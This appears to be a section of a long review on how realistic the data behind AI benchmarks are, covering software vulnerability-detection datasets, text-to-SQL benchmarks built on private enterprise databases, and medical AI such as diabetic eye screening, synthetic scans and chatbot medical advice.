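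Even the datasets of real code had serious labelling errors. Ding and colleagues had three people review 50 functions labelled as flawed from each of several collections. In the FFmpeg and QEMU set, only 24% were actually flawed. An earlier audit had put the figure for Big-Vul at 25%. Ding's reviewers used a strict standard, counting a function as flawed only if the flaw lay in that function alone, but many of the functions came from code changes that had not fixed any security flaw.

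Labels this poor give a good detector a low score. If the 24% figure holds for the whole FFmpeg and QEMU set, and the functions labelled sound really are sound, a perfect detector would have 100% precision and 24% recall, for an F1 of 39%. Flagging every function gives an F1 of 62%. The low scores on that dataset are therefore weak evidence about how well the detectors find flaws.

PrimeVul uses two stricter rules. It labels a function as flawed if a security fix changed only that function, or if the official description of the flaw points to it. Reviewers agreed with 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second. Ding and colleagues also removed duplicates and split the data by date, so that models train on older code and are tested on newer code.

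StarCoder2, a language model for code with seven billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.3% when trained and tested on the dataset Big-Vul. The same trained model scored 3.1% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul raised that to 18.1%. PrimeVul differs from Big-Vul in its labels, duplicates, split by date and share of flawed functions, so this comparison can't show how much each difference affects the scores.

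Exact copies of training functions made up 12.7% of the flawed functions in Big-Vul's test set. Memorising them could have raised StarCoder2's recall by at most 12.7 percentage points, though near-copies may have added more. Label errors and class balance can each change a detector's score enough to be mistaken for a failure on realistic code. Nong and colleagues cite a study of three detectors in which label errors lowered F1 by up to 20.7%, and another in which one model's F1 changed by more than 36% between balanced and unbalanced versions of the same real data.

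A change in the kind of example can hurt performance just as much even when every example is real. Nong and colleagues describe models trained to recognise security fixes using fixes linked to the main US database of known flaws. The models' F1 scores fell by up to 90% on fixes found elsewhere.

Removing copies and splitting by date take little work compared with checking labels. Labelling Devign's data took four security professionals 600 hours. Yet Nong and colleagues considered overlap between training and test data a relevant issue for 90 datasets, and 54 of these have no reported effective guard against it.

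### Did the benchmarks favour the wrong methods?

The drift argument depends on cases in which more realistic data change which method performs best. The clearest case comes from tools that look for memory errors such as buffer overflows. *Evaluating and comparing memory error vulnerability detectors* (2021) compared five open-source tools and found no single best one. Nong and colleagues report that the tools' ranking inverted between test suites and that artificial flaws were easier to find than real ones. In *An empirical study of memory vulnerability detection techniques*, Nong reports a best F1 of 87% on an artificial suite and 72% on a partly real one. A team that chose its tool using the artificial suite could have picked the wrong one, though five tools are a small sample.

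Devign had the lowest of the four published scores in the table, but in the ReVeal results it came first or second on both real datasets after retraining. This looks like another reversal, but the published scores came from tests of different difficulty, and only Devign's was measured on purely real code. Anyone who chose a detector by its published score would have chosen badly, but a shared benchmark, even an artificial one, might have ranked the four correctly.

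Which models do best on PrimeVul depends on the measure. Of the five models tested, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5 had the highest F1 on Big-Vul and the lowest on PrimeVul after training on it, though only 3.4 points separated the best from the worst on PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues also showed the models 564 flawed functions alongside their repaired versions and counted the pairs in which a model labelled both correctly. CodeGen2.5 came first with 17 pairs and StarCoder2 second with 13, but random guessing would have got about 128. The models all performed so poorly that their ranking is of little use in deciding which method to pursue.

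Mined datasets may have done more harm by leading researchers to study the wrong task. The datasets contain single functions, so researchers built classifiers that judge each function in isolation. Ding and colleagues suspect that this "may be asking an impossible question", because whether a function is safe usually depends on the rest of the program. If they are right, years of comparing these classifiers did little to help developers, even if the rankings were correct.

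This drift happened because researchers had no easy way to find out which parts of deployed code were flawed. They did have access to deployment data, contrary to the argument's fourth premise, since Chromium, Debian and thousands of other projects are public.

### Training on fragments, testing on whole programs

The survey by Nong and colleagues shows how much the data have changed since then. From 1,522 papers on vulnerability data, they read 111 in depth, which contributed 93 datasets. They graded one of the 41 datasets of code samples as real-world, compared with 16 of the 24 executable datasets.

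That contrast partly follows from how Nong and colleagues defined the grades. A dataset of single functions could not earn the real-world grade, however authentic its flaws. The only code-sample dataset that earned it consists of whole smart contracts, which are small programs that run on a blockchain. Nong and colleagues therefore also counted the components separately. Of the 41 datasets, 20 take their flaws from real projects or public records of flaws, three keep each sample in the unit in which people deploy it, and two do both. Lost context is thus a more common problem than invented flaws. The 111 papers are a deliberate selection of influential and unusual work, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

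None of the 24 executable datasets was used for training in the paper that introduced it, compared with 25 of the 41 code-sample datasets. Better data have therefore improved the tests more than the training, although companies may train on executable cases without saying so publicly. The share of datasets with independently checked labels rose from 50% among those published up to 2023 to 67% among those from 2026, because more of the new datasets were executable. Among code-sample datasets, the share fell from three of eight to two of seven.

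One way to get more training data is to insert flaws into sound code. *Generating Realistic Vulnerabilities via Neural Code Editing* (2022) tested three neural code editors, models that insert flaws but do not detect them. Nong and colleagues report that the editors reached 79.40% accuracy on synthetic code and 10.03% on real code. They attribute the gap solely to where the code came from, but code written for a test suite also tends to be simpler, which may explain part of the gap.

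Later generators work better on real code. One based on language models succeeded in 88% of its attempts to insert a flaw. Generating enough samples has been less of a problem than making them correct. The generator VinJ produced 686,000 samples, but only 69% were flawed. In another project, detectors stopped improving after training on about 5,000 generated samples. Most developers argue that their samples are realistic because detectors trained on them improve. Running the samples to check that the flaws are real would provide more direct evidence.

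### Language-model systems on executable cases

Ding and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the pairs of flawed and repaired functions. Even when it reasoned step by step, it labelled both correctly in only 12.9% of pairs, fewer than the 22.7% expected from guessing. That result is from early 2024 and is weak evidence about the models of 2026. *SecCodePRM* (February 2026) found that general-purpose open models still struggled to spot flaws in partial code. GPT-oss-120B, the largest it discusses, was fairly precise but missed many flaws, and a much smaller model trained for the task did better. The test covered only open models working on fragments, so it doesn't show how well the strongest systems can find flaws in a whole program.

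Systems that can run code have had more success. Nong and colleagues describe three from late 2025 and 2026 that try to produce an input that sets off a flaw:

- One, given the developers' repairs, reproduced more than half of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel.
- PBFuzz triggered 57 of the 129 flaws in a benchmark called Magma, including 17 that no earlier method had reached.
- ChainDelta reproduced 16 of 25 flaws in software for the Ethereum blockchain, and found four that nobody had disclosed.

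These systems have done something the older classifiers could not, but the two groups' scores are not comparable. A system that starts from a repair already has the flaw's rough location, while a detector has to search code that is mostly sound. The four new flaws found by ChainDelta are the closest of these results to detection. The published figures don't include how many flaws a system misses when it searches an unfamiliar program without a repair to start from.

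Running the code can also reduce the base-rate problem, because a system that reports a flaw only after triggering it raises few false alarms, however much sound code it checks. The system can still miss flaws, and a developer still has to judge whether a crash matters for security.

A high score on known flaws may also reflect memory, because the model's training data may have included descriptions of the flaws and their fixes. Nong and colleagues cite work in which models did well on public benchmarks but far worse on flaws disclosed after their training data ended. Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent this by using private industrial code, altering public code without changing what it does, or leaving out flaws that already have a published working demonstration.

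## Turning questions into queries on company databases

Getting an answer from a database usually means writing a query in SQL, a language in which the user states exactly which tables to combine and which rows to keep. Many employees who need the answers can't write SQL, so text-to-SQL systems translate their questions from ordinary language into queries. Companies rarely let outsiders see their databases, so researchers who build these systems have had to rely mostly on public data.

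### One question, two databases

Suppose someone at a university asks, "Which subjects met in the Stata building in J-term 2025?" A tidy database might hold the answer in three tables:

```
subjects:   subject_id, title
buildings:  building_id, name
meetings:   subject_id, building_id, term
```

The table and column names match the words of the question, so the query is easy to write. Each JOIN line below matches rows in two tables by a shared identifier.

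```
SELECT DISTINCT subjects.title
FROM meetings
JOIN subjects  ON subjects.subject_id = meetings.subject_id
JOIN buildings ON buildings.building_id = meetings.building_id
WHERE buildings.name = 'Stata' AND meetings.term = 'J-term 2025';
```

The same question is much harder to answer from a data warehouse, a large database that gathers records from an organisation's separate systems. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) and *BenchPress* (Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues, 2025) describe parts of the warehouse at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The column MEET_PLACE, which gives the place where a subject meets, corresponds to the column FCLT_ROOM_KEY in a table of rooms, but nothing in the database records the link. The table of rooms identifies buildings by number, so a system has to look in another table to learn that Stata is number 32, and that table may list the building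 as the Ray and Maria Stata Center.

The system also has to interpret "J-term" as MIT's one-month January term and choose between two tables of academic terms. ACADEMIC_TERMS covers only the current period, while ACADEMIC_TERMS_ALL includes past terms. If the system picks ACADEMIC_TERMS, the query will probably run without an error and return an empty list, and the user may conclude that no subject met there.

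Researchers usually score these systems by execution accuracy. They run the system's query and a human-written reference query on the same database, and count the answer as correct if the results match. This gives credit to correct queries that are written differently from the reference. It can also give credit to a wrong query, because two queries with different meanings can happen to return the same rows, as *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out. A correct query can also be marked wrong when a question has several good answers. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a list of customers. Names, ID numbers or both could be right, but most scoring software accepts only one reference query.

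### From Spider to BEAVER

Spider, released in 2018, has 10,181 questions about 200 databases. Its test databases do not appear in the training data, so a system must handle unfamiliar tables, but the tables are few and the queries short. BIRD followed in 2023 with 12,751 questions and 33.4 gigabytes of data. According to the project's page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, its databases keep the messy values of their real sources. BIRD also supplies the background knowledge that a question requires, such as a note that only an account's owner can take out a loan, which someone in a company would have to find first.

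The team behind Spider released Spider 2.0 in 2024. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* describes 632 problems based on how companies use databases. Many of these databases have over 1,000 columns and are stored in commercial cloud systems. Solving one problem can take several queries, some more than 100 lines long. Chen and colleagues object that Spider 2.0 and its predecessors still rely on public databases or on queries adapted from tutorials and forums.

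BEAVER is an enterprise benchmark that draws on three private data warehouses with 812 tables in all. It has 254 queries that people had actually run and 8,874 that the researchers composed from patterns in those queries. The warehouses belong to a university, a research laboratory and a residential facility, so the benchmark has no data from an ordinary commercial firm.

Chen and colleagues compared the four benchmarks. The table gives averages, and a token here is roughly a word or symbol.

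| Benchmark | Tables per database | Columns per database | Tokens per query | Joins per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 5.1 | 25.7 | 22.0 | 0.6 |
| BIRD | 6.8 | 72.5 | 37.3 | 0.9 |
| Spider 2.0 | 52.6 | 803.6 | 144.5 | 2.4 |
| BEAVER | 101.5 | 869.4 | 316.7 | 5.7 |

Wenz and colleagues looked at the university warehouse alone and found that it differs from public benchmarks in ways that have little to do with size. Its queries contain 5.5 calculations such as sums and averages, against fewer than one in Spider and BIRD. About 15% of its values are missing, against none in the public benchmarks by the same measure. Its column names are also more alike. On a scale where 100% means that no names repeat, the warehouse scored 45.9%, Spider about 73% and BIRD about 79%. Public benchmarks can lack this ambiguity even when they are as large as the warehouse. BIRD's tables have about four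 times as many rows as the warehouse's, and FIBEN, another public benchmark, has more tables and longer queries.

### Old scores and new ones

The best-known evidence of a gap dates from the release of Spider 2.0. An agent (a system that works in several steps, checking its progress) built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 91.2% of the tasks in Spider, 73.0% in BIRD and 17.0% in Spider 2.0. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of the field, cites this result.

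XLANG Lab withdrew the original Spider 2.0 tasks in May 2025, so nobody can compare a new system directly with the 17.0% score. The main track since then has been Spider 2.0-Snow, which has 547 self-contained questions. An o1-preview agent scored 23.58% on it, and by the end of May 2026 the leading system, Native mini, had reached 90.31%.

*Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top score on the BIRD benchmark's leaderboard was 82% in August 2026. It adds that two general-purpose models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, can reach about 85%, at a high cost per query. People score 92.96%. Zhu and colleagues trained a single model past human-level accuracy, using expert-verified training examples and a reward that better reflected whether a query was right.

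Scores on private data have stayed far lower. The best result Chen and colleagues report on BEAVER is 11.4%, from an agent called ReFoRCE running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They contrast it with ReFoRCE's 62.9% on Spider 2.0-Snow, but that run used a different model, OpenAI's o3. The closest match on BEAVER is ReFoRCE with o4-mini, a smaller model of the same generation, which scored 10.6%. The choice of model is unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after these tests and would probably score higher on both BEAVER and the public benchmarks.

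### Rules found only in business documents

A company's tables rarely record what its staff mean by "revenue" or when its financial year begins. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the *EntSQL* benchmark around such rules. They collected real user questions about one enterprise's finance, treasury, staff and other business. Experts wrote a reference query for each question, short notes on the rules it depends on, and a longer business document containing those rules. Of the 1,066 questions, 96% need knowledge that neither the question nor the table definitions provide.

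Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did best of eight systems. It answered 6.8% of the questions from the table definitions alone, 15.9% with the document and 21.4% with the short notes. Liao and colleagues also gave a sample of 212 questions to human experts:

| Information provided | Claude Code | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Table definitions | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Definitions and business document | 14.6% | 46.2% |
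| Definitions and short notes | 20.3% | 84.0% |

Replacing the document with notes raised the experts' score by 38 points and Claude Code's by 6. Most of the experts' difficulty was in finding the right rule, while Claude Code usually failed even when given the rule. In a separate check of 982 failures by another model, Qwen 3.6 Max, more than half were due to a wrong filter, such as a missing condition on which rows to count.

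The experts' 46.2% suggests that some documents may not settle the answer, so a sensible query can fail to match the reference. But with the notes the experts missed only 34 of the 212 questions, so faulty references can't account for many of Claude Code's 169 misses under the same conditions. The eight systems did worst on the finance questions, which make up a third of the benchmark, averaging 0.1% even with the notes. If finance questions also made up a third of the sample, the experts must have answered at least half of them correctly with the notes.

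EntSQL is easier than real work in one respect. Its documents average only about 4,000 tokens, or a few pages, and the system receives the right one, whereas an employee would have to find it among all the others.

In BEAVER, by contrast, long analytical queries caused more difficulty than internal facts did. Chen and colleagues composed three types of queries so they could vary internal knowledge and complexity separately. ReFoRCE averaged 32.0% on simple queries that depend on internal facts, 7.2% on complex queries that don't, and 5.4% on complex queries that do.

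Chen and colleagues then gave the systems the correct tables, links between tables, columns and internal facts, along with a breakdown of each question into steps. ReFoRCE's average rose from 9.5% to 25.9%. In a sample of the remaining errors, 46.8% were in how the query was built, such as grouping rows at the wrong level, and 35.2% were in the choice of tables, columns or links. However, BEAVER's internal facts are mostly codes like Stata's 32, which are easier to apply than an accounting rule. Results on both benchmarks suggest that better documentation would help today's systems but wouldn't bring them close to the experts.

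### Wrong reference answers

Errors in the benchmarks may explain some of the low scores. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited 498 BIRD questions and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose reference queries were public. An AI reviewer flagged suspect cases, and human SQL experts made every final decision. Jin and Zhu found errors in 52.8% of the BIRD examples and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples, counting ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries.

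One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten. A system that correctly left kindergarten out could be marked wrong. A Spider 2.0-Snow question asks about the weather around a given latitude and longitude, but its reference query swaps the two numbers.

Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and reran all 16 open-source agents from the leaderboard. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. Other agents moved by up to nine places in either direction. The rank correlation between scores on the sample and on the full development set (1 means an identical order) fell from 0.85 to 0.32 after the corrections. With only 100 questions, agents with similar scores can easily trade places by chance, but a rise of 19 points is harder to explain that way. Anyone who used the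 old leaderboard to choose among these agents could have chosen badly, even if BIRD's databases had been perfectly realistic.

Faulty scoring doesn't explain the gap between BIRD and private warehouses, because correcting BIRD raised its best score and widened the gap. The errors matter more for Spider 2.0. If every flawed example had caused a correct query to fail, a perfect system would have scored only 37% on the 121 questions Jin and Zhu examined. That is a worst case, because a correct query can still match the reference for an ambiguous question. The audit also covered the later Snow track, not the tasks behind the 17.0%. Still, part of the drop on Spider 2.0 was probably due to worse reference answers.

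The rise to 90.31% should also be interpreted cautiously. The Spider 2.0 team revised the reference queries in October 2025, after the audit, so older and newer scores may not be comparable. In December 2024, the team had also published the expected results for every question, so developers can see which questions their systems fail and adjust the systems until they pass.

At least two students and two database administrators reviewed each question written for a real query in BEAVER, which reports about 83% agreement. Even if a sixth of the references were wrong, a perfect system would score above 80%, so that many errors can't explain a best score of 11.4%.

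### Methods built for public databases

Text-to-SQL is a fairly clear example of the change in ranking that the drift argument depends on. DIN-SQL breaks a question into steps and has the model correct its own work. DAIL-SQL selects worked examples to show the model. On BIRD's leaderboard in 2023, DAIL-SQL scored 57.41% with GPT-4, DIN-SQL 55.90% and GPT-4 alone 54.89%. On BEAVER, Chen and colleagues compared both methods with simply showing the model a few examples. The order was reversed for all seven models tested, with averages of 7.6% for the simple approach, 5.1% for DIN-SQL and 3.6% for DAIL-SQL. They blame the examples built into the two methods, which suit the short queries in Spider and BIRD.

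The margins on BIRD were small, and the simple approach on BEAVER was given examples, so it was not quite the same baseline as GPT-4 alone. The harm also seems to have been temporary. ReFoRCE, which explores the database before writing its query, beat the other three methods on BEAVER with every model. It had already scored 31% to 63%, depending on the model, on Spider 2.0-Snow, a public benchmark with large, awkward databases. DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL with GPT-4o scored 0% and 2.2% there. Spider 2.0-Snow was therefore realistic enough to identify the method that also did best on private databases.

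The contribution of synthetic training data is less clear. Developers train models on large machine-made collections such as SynSQL to raise their scores on public benchmarks. OmniSQL, the generator behind SynSQL, uses a language model to write queries for a given set of tables at a chosen level of complexity. Chen and colleagues argue that generators of this kind draw on what the model has learned from public databases, and so are poorly suited to private ones the model has never seen. This is plausible, but they did not test any models trained on such data. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without SynSQL and score both versions on private warehouses.

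A model trained on SynSQL could learn to write longer and more varied queries, which BEAVER's results suggest would be useful, but it could not learn facts specific to one organization from that data, such as that Stata is building 32.

### Why companies don't share, and what researchers use instead

A company database may reveal salaries or performance figures, and the queries show what managers were trying to find out. Even cooperative organisations set limits. Security rules allowed Chen and colleagues only one month of query logs and reports, which yielded the 254 real queries. The team had to anonymise both the tables and the queries before release. Liao and colleagues replaced names, dates and amounts, and made the same replacements in every linked table so that the joins still worked. They concede that this may have removed details that matter in real use.

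The logs are useful for more than testing. *BEAVER* grew out of a pilot study, *Making LLMs Work for Enterprise Data Tasks* (2024), in which GPT-4 had to identify the right tables for 37 questions about the MIT warehouse. It succeeded on 40% with the table definitions. Adding written rules made no difference, but adding past queries raised the success rate to 48%. The gain is only about three questions, though it fits the experience of Wenz and colleagues, who used past queries to work out what ambiguous columns meant.

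Logs also contain queries without the questions that prompted them. For BEAVER, students and database administrators later wrote questions to fit the real queries, with instructions to remove ambiguity and mention every condition in each query. These questions are more precise than those most employees would ask. EntSQL is more realistic in this respect because it began with users' own questions.

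Wenz and colleagues built BenchPress to speed up this work so that companies can create their own private benchmarks. A language model drafts several descriptions of each query, and a person chooses and corrects one. In a study with 18 participants, describing the BEAVER queries took about 16 minutes with BenchPress and 102 minutes by hand, and the descriptions written with BenchPress were more accurate (86.1% versus 60.1%). A company can use such a benchmark to avoid buying a system that fails on its own data, but outside researchers still won't have access to the benchmark.

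Many studies use public data in place of company databases. Even Tummalapenta and Addanki (2026), engineers at JPMorgan Chase, built the "enterprise" benchmark in *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL* from public sources: Czech bank records from BIRD, American company filings and a sample sales database. They were studying follow-up questions such as "Which year was higher?", which analysts ask constantly and most benchmarks leave out. Public data suit that purpose well because the difficulty lies in the conversation, but the largest of the three databases has only 13 tables.

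Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, invented a data warehouse for a chain of car dealers, with approved definitions of revenue and profit, rules for combining tables, and limits on which dealers' records each user may see. On 35% to 47% of questions, systems that had exact definitions but no access policy returned records the user was not allowed to see. None of the four benchmarks from Spider to BEAVER tests for this failure.

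But an invented warehouse contains only the difficulties its designer thought of. Pillai's warehouse has 11 tables, each with a stated purpose and a name like fact_vehicle_sale. It reproduces the rules of a business but not the duplicated tables and forgotten abbreviations that build up over decades.

BEAVER's mixture of real tables and composed queries keeps more of that clutter. Chen and colleagues found that ReFoRCE averaged 9.5% on the composed queries and 8.2% on the real ones, and that all four methods ranked the same on both. The matching ranks are better evidence that composed queries can stand in for real ones than the similar averages, which depend on how many simple queries the researchers chose to include. The composed queries may still be unusually long. BEAVER's queries now average 316.7 tokens, while Wenz and colleagues counted 99.8 in the university warehouse's part of an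 earlier version. The two papers' counts for BIRD differ by only about a fifth, so different counting methods are unlikely to explain the threefold gap.

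## Medical images and medical advice

Hospitals have even stronger reasons than companies to keep their data private, so developers of medical AI rely heavily on selected photographs, synthetic scans and written cases. Several groups have checked how well these substitutes prepare a system for ordinary clinics and people.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. Google Health had built a system that recognised the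 disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system on eye photographs at 11 Thai clinics. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any picture below a quality threshold, to keep its results accurate. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their photographs. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that blurs and dark areas can hide the parts of the eye that the system has to analyze.

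Patients with rejected photographs had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing the pictures. The system ran on remote servers, and uploading each image took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said slow internet had limited the clinic to ten patients in its first two hours. During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs and the patients' records before anyone had to travel.

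The training photographs were real, but they included too few bad pictures, so their distribution was unrealistic. Models tested on tumour slides from unseen hospitals gave wrong answers, whereas the system in Thailand often gave no answer at all. A test that uses only good photographs can't reveal that problem.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and a fifth of the photographs in each group are unreadable. A system that catches 95% of the disease in readable photographs would find 76 of the 100 cases. Its published sensitivity, the medical term for recall, would still be 95% if the study left out unreadable photographs. Referring everyone with an unreadable photograph would reach 20 more patients with the disease, but it would also send 180 healthy people to a specialist. Leaving out unreadable photographs is common. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up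 appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites an earlier review that found nearly 31 eye-screening studies had done so.

### Eye screening since 2020

Google's system has proved accurate on the photographs it accepts. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), a prospective study of 7,651 Thai patients, found it 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked the system after it had screened about 600,000 people in southern India. On a random sample of readable photographs, it caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the rest. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so those patients still got a referral.

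The system still rejected 947 of the 4,537 photographs in the sample (20.9%) as unreadable, while human experts rejected 596 (13.1%). The experts could therefore grade at least 351 photographs that the system rejected. The system rejected nearly a third of photographs from people over 60. It found disease that required referral in at most 906 photographs, so unreadable photographs were a more common reason for referral than visible disease. This happened even though Google's training data included local images, from Indian hospitals. Brant and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google, say the rejection threshold was deliberately set to favour accuracy and that each institution could adjust it. They also left out photographs on which three graders could not agree, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

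Accepting every photograph causes a different problem. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective study in ten Danish general practices. Staff photographed patients' eyes during routine diabetes appointments, and eye specialists later gave the patients a full examination. The software, an older commercial program that looks only for red spots on the retina, accepted every image, including the 18.6% that human checkers judged ungradable.

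The program caught 14 of the 19 diseased eyes, a sensitivity of 73.7%. When Krogh and colleagues removed the ungradable images, sensitivity rose to 80.0%, but this also excluded four diseased eyes, two of which the program had missed. With only 19 diseased eyes, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 51% to 88%. The data also date from 2022 and 2023, so the study is better evidence of the danger of accepting bad images than of the accuracy of current software.

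Better rooms and training may reduce the number of unreadable eye images. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues set up darkrooms with sealed windows in Indian public clinics and trained the camera operators for 15 days (*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, 2025). Patients sat in the dark for at least two minutes to let their pupils widen. Human graders could not read 3.2% of eyes in the first phase and 7.3% in the second. The study had no comparison clinics without darkrooms, but both figures are toward the low end of the range in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of deployed eye-screening systems in which 3% to 24% of images were ungradable.

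The commercial systems varied in reliability even when the pictures were good. In the first phase, one of the three systems that Duggal and colleagues tested found disease in 446 of 500 eyes, while the human reference grader found it in 133. They chose the best of the three for use at a community health centre in Punjab. The paper gives its sensitivity there as 99.6%, but this must be a mistake. The system found disease in 124 eyes and the experts found it in 189, so it can't have caught more than 66% of cases. It did better on disease serious enough to need a referral, catching 78.9%.

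Even a correct referral helps only if the patient goes. Of the 64 people referred from the health centre, the researchers reached 28 by telephone, and only nine of those had seen an eye doctor. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

### Adding synthetic scans and replacing real ones

Many hospitals have too few images of a disease to train a model. They can train a generator on the scans they have and use it to make new ones. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, 2026) reviews 160 studies of diagnostic models trained on such images. In about three-quarters of them, the generator was a generative adversarial network, which learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

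Most of the models classified scans, for instance as healthy or diseased. Others did segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour. Researchers usually score an outline with the Dice coefficient. If A is the area the model marks and B is the area an expert marks, then

Dice = 2 × (area shared by A and B) / (area of A + area of B)

A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. If both areas cover 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 0.8.

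When researchers replaced all the real training images with synthetic ones, the median change in Dice was −10.2%. When they added synthetic images to the real ones, most scores rose:

| Measure | Median change from adding synthetic images |
|---|---|
| Precision | +7.8% |
| F1 | +5.5% |
| Recall | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| Specificity (share of healthy cases correctly cleared) | +1.5% |
| Dice | +1.2% |

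These are relative changes, so a Dice score of 0.80 would fall to about 0.72 after the median loss or rise to about 0.81 after the median gain.

Replacing real images with synthetic ones probably does worse than keeping both, because a generator can lose information. It learns from a limited set of scans and may reproduce the common appearances of a disease better than the rare ones. If developers then discard the real scans, the diagnostic model is never trained on whatever the generator left out. It may also learn the generator's own flaws, such as an unnatural texture, because the training set has no real images to correct them.

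Developers can also choose which kinds of images to add. Suppose a hospital has 900 healthy scans and 100 diseased ones. A model trained on them can do fairly well by calling almost everything healthy. Adding 800 synthetic diseased scans makes the two groups equal in size, so a model that did this would get about half the training scans wrong. The synthetic scans contain little new information about the disease, but they add variations on the hospital's existing scans and give the diseased ones more weight in training. Part of the gain may also come simply from having more images, since many of the studies at least doubled the training set.

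The smaller gain in segmentation may be due to the labels. To train a classifier, a label only has to be right about whether a synthetic scan contains a tumour, but to train a segmentation model, it also has to mark exactly where the tumour ends. If the outline of a round tumour 20 pixels across extends one pixel too far on every side, the label "tumour" is still correct, but the outline's Dice score against the true edge is only about 0.90. A model that learned to copy such outlines would lose nearly ten points because of an error that is hard to see. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but say researchers still need to test it directly.

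Synthetic images may help most where real ones are very scarce. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* (2025), a model trained on 181 real bone scans from one hospital did little better than chance on scans from elsewhere. The researchers report that adding synthetic scans improved its results on outside data.

Replacement doesn't always fail, however. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* (2025) describes classifiers that recognise leukaemia in microscope images. The researchers replaced the real training images with synthetic ones, 10% at a time, and tested each version on images from real patients. Accuracy stayed stable as the synthetic share grew. The classifiers labelled whole images, so they did not depend on exact outlines. The 160 studies in the review include no microscopy, so its medians may not apply to microscope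 images.

The medians are also uncertain for the scans the review covers. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues rated only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) as having a low risk of bias, and found serious gaps in statistical reporting in 79. They could not weight the results by sample size, so a small experiment counts as much as a large one, and a study that reported several results counts several times. Researchers may also be less likely to publish results for a generator that did not help.

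Another concern was whether studies had kept the images used to build the generator separate from the test images. If the generator is trained on images from a patient in the test set, its synthetic scans can carry details of that patient into the training data and inflate the test score. The bias ratings are approximate, since the two reviewers initially agreed on only 55% of them.

Generators can memorise their training images, so synthetic scans don't automatically protect patients' privacy. The bone-scan researchers searched their synthetic images for exact copies of real ones and found none. This check is useful but doesn't rule out subtler leaks.

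### Medical advice from chatbots

Language models were already scoring almost perfectly on medical licensing exams by the time chatbots became popular sources of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions the symptoms might indicate.

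The trial had 1,298 adult participants in the United Kingdom, who imagined that they were the patient. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the control, used a search engine or went directly to trusted websites, most often the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses, each naming a course of action and the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers also gave the full written cases directly to the models.

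| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

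On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the full text and in about 69% when they had only what a participant told them. Much of that drop probably came from missing details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the participant mentioned further symptoms later.

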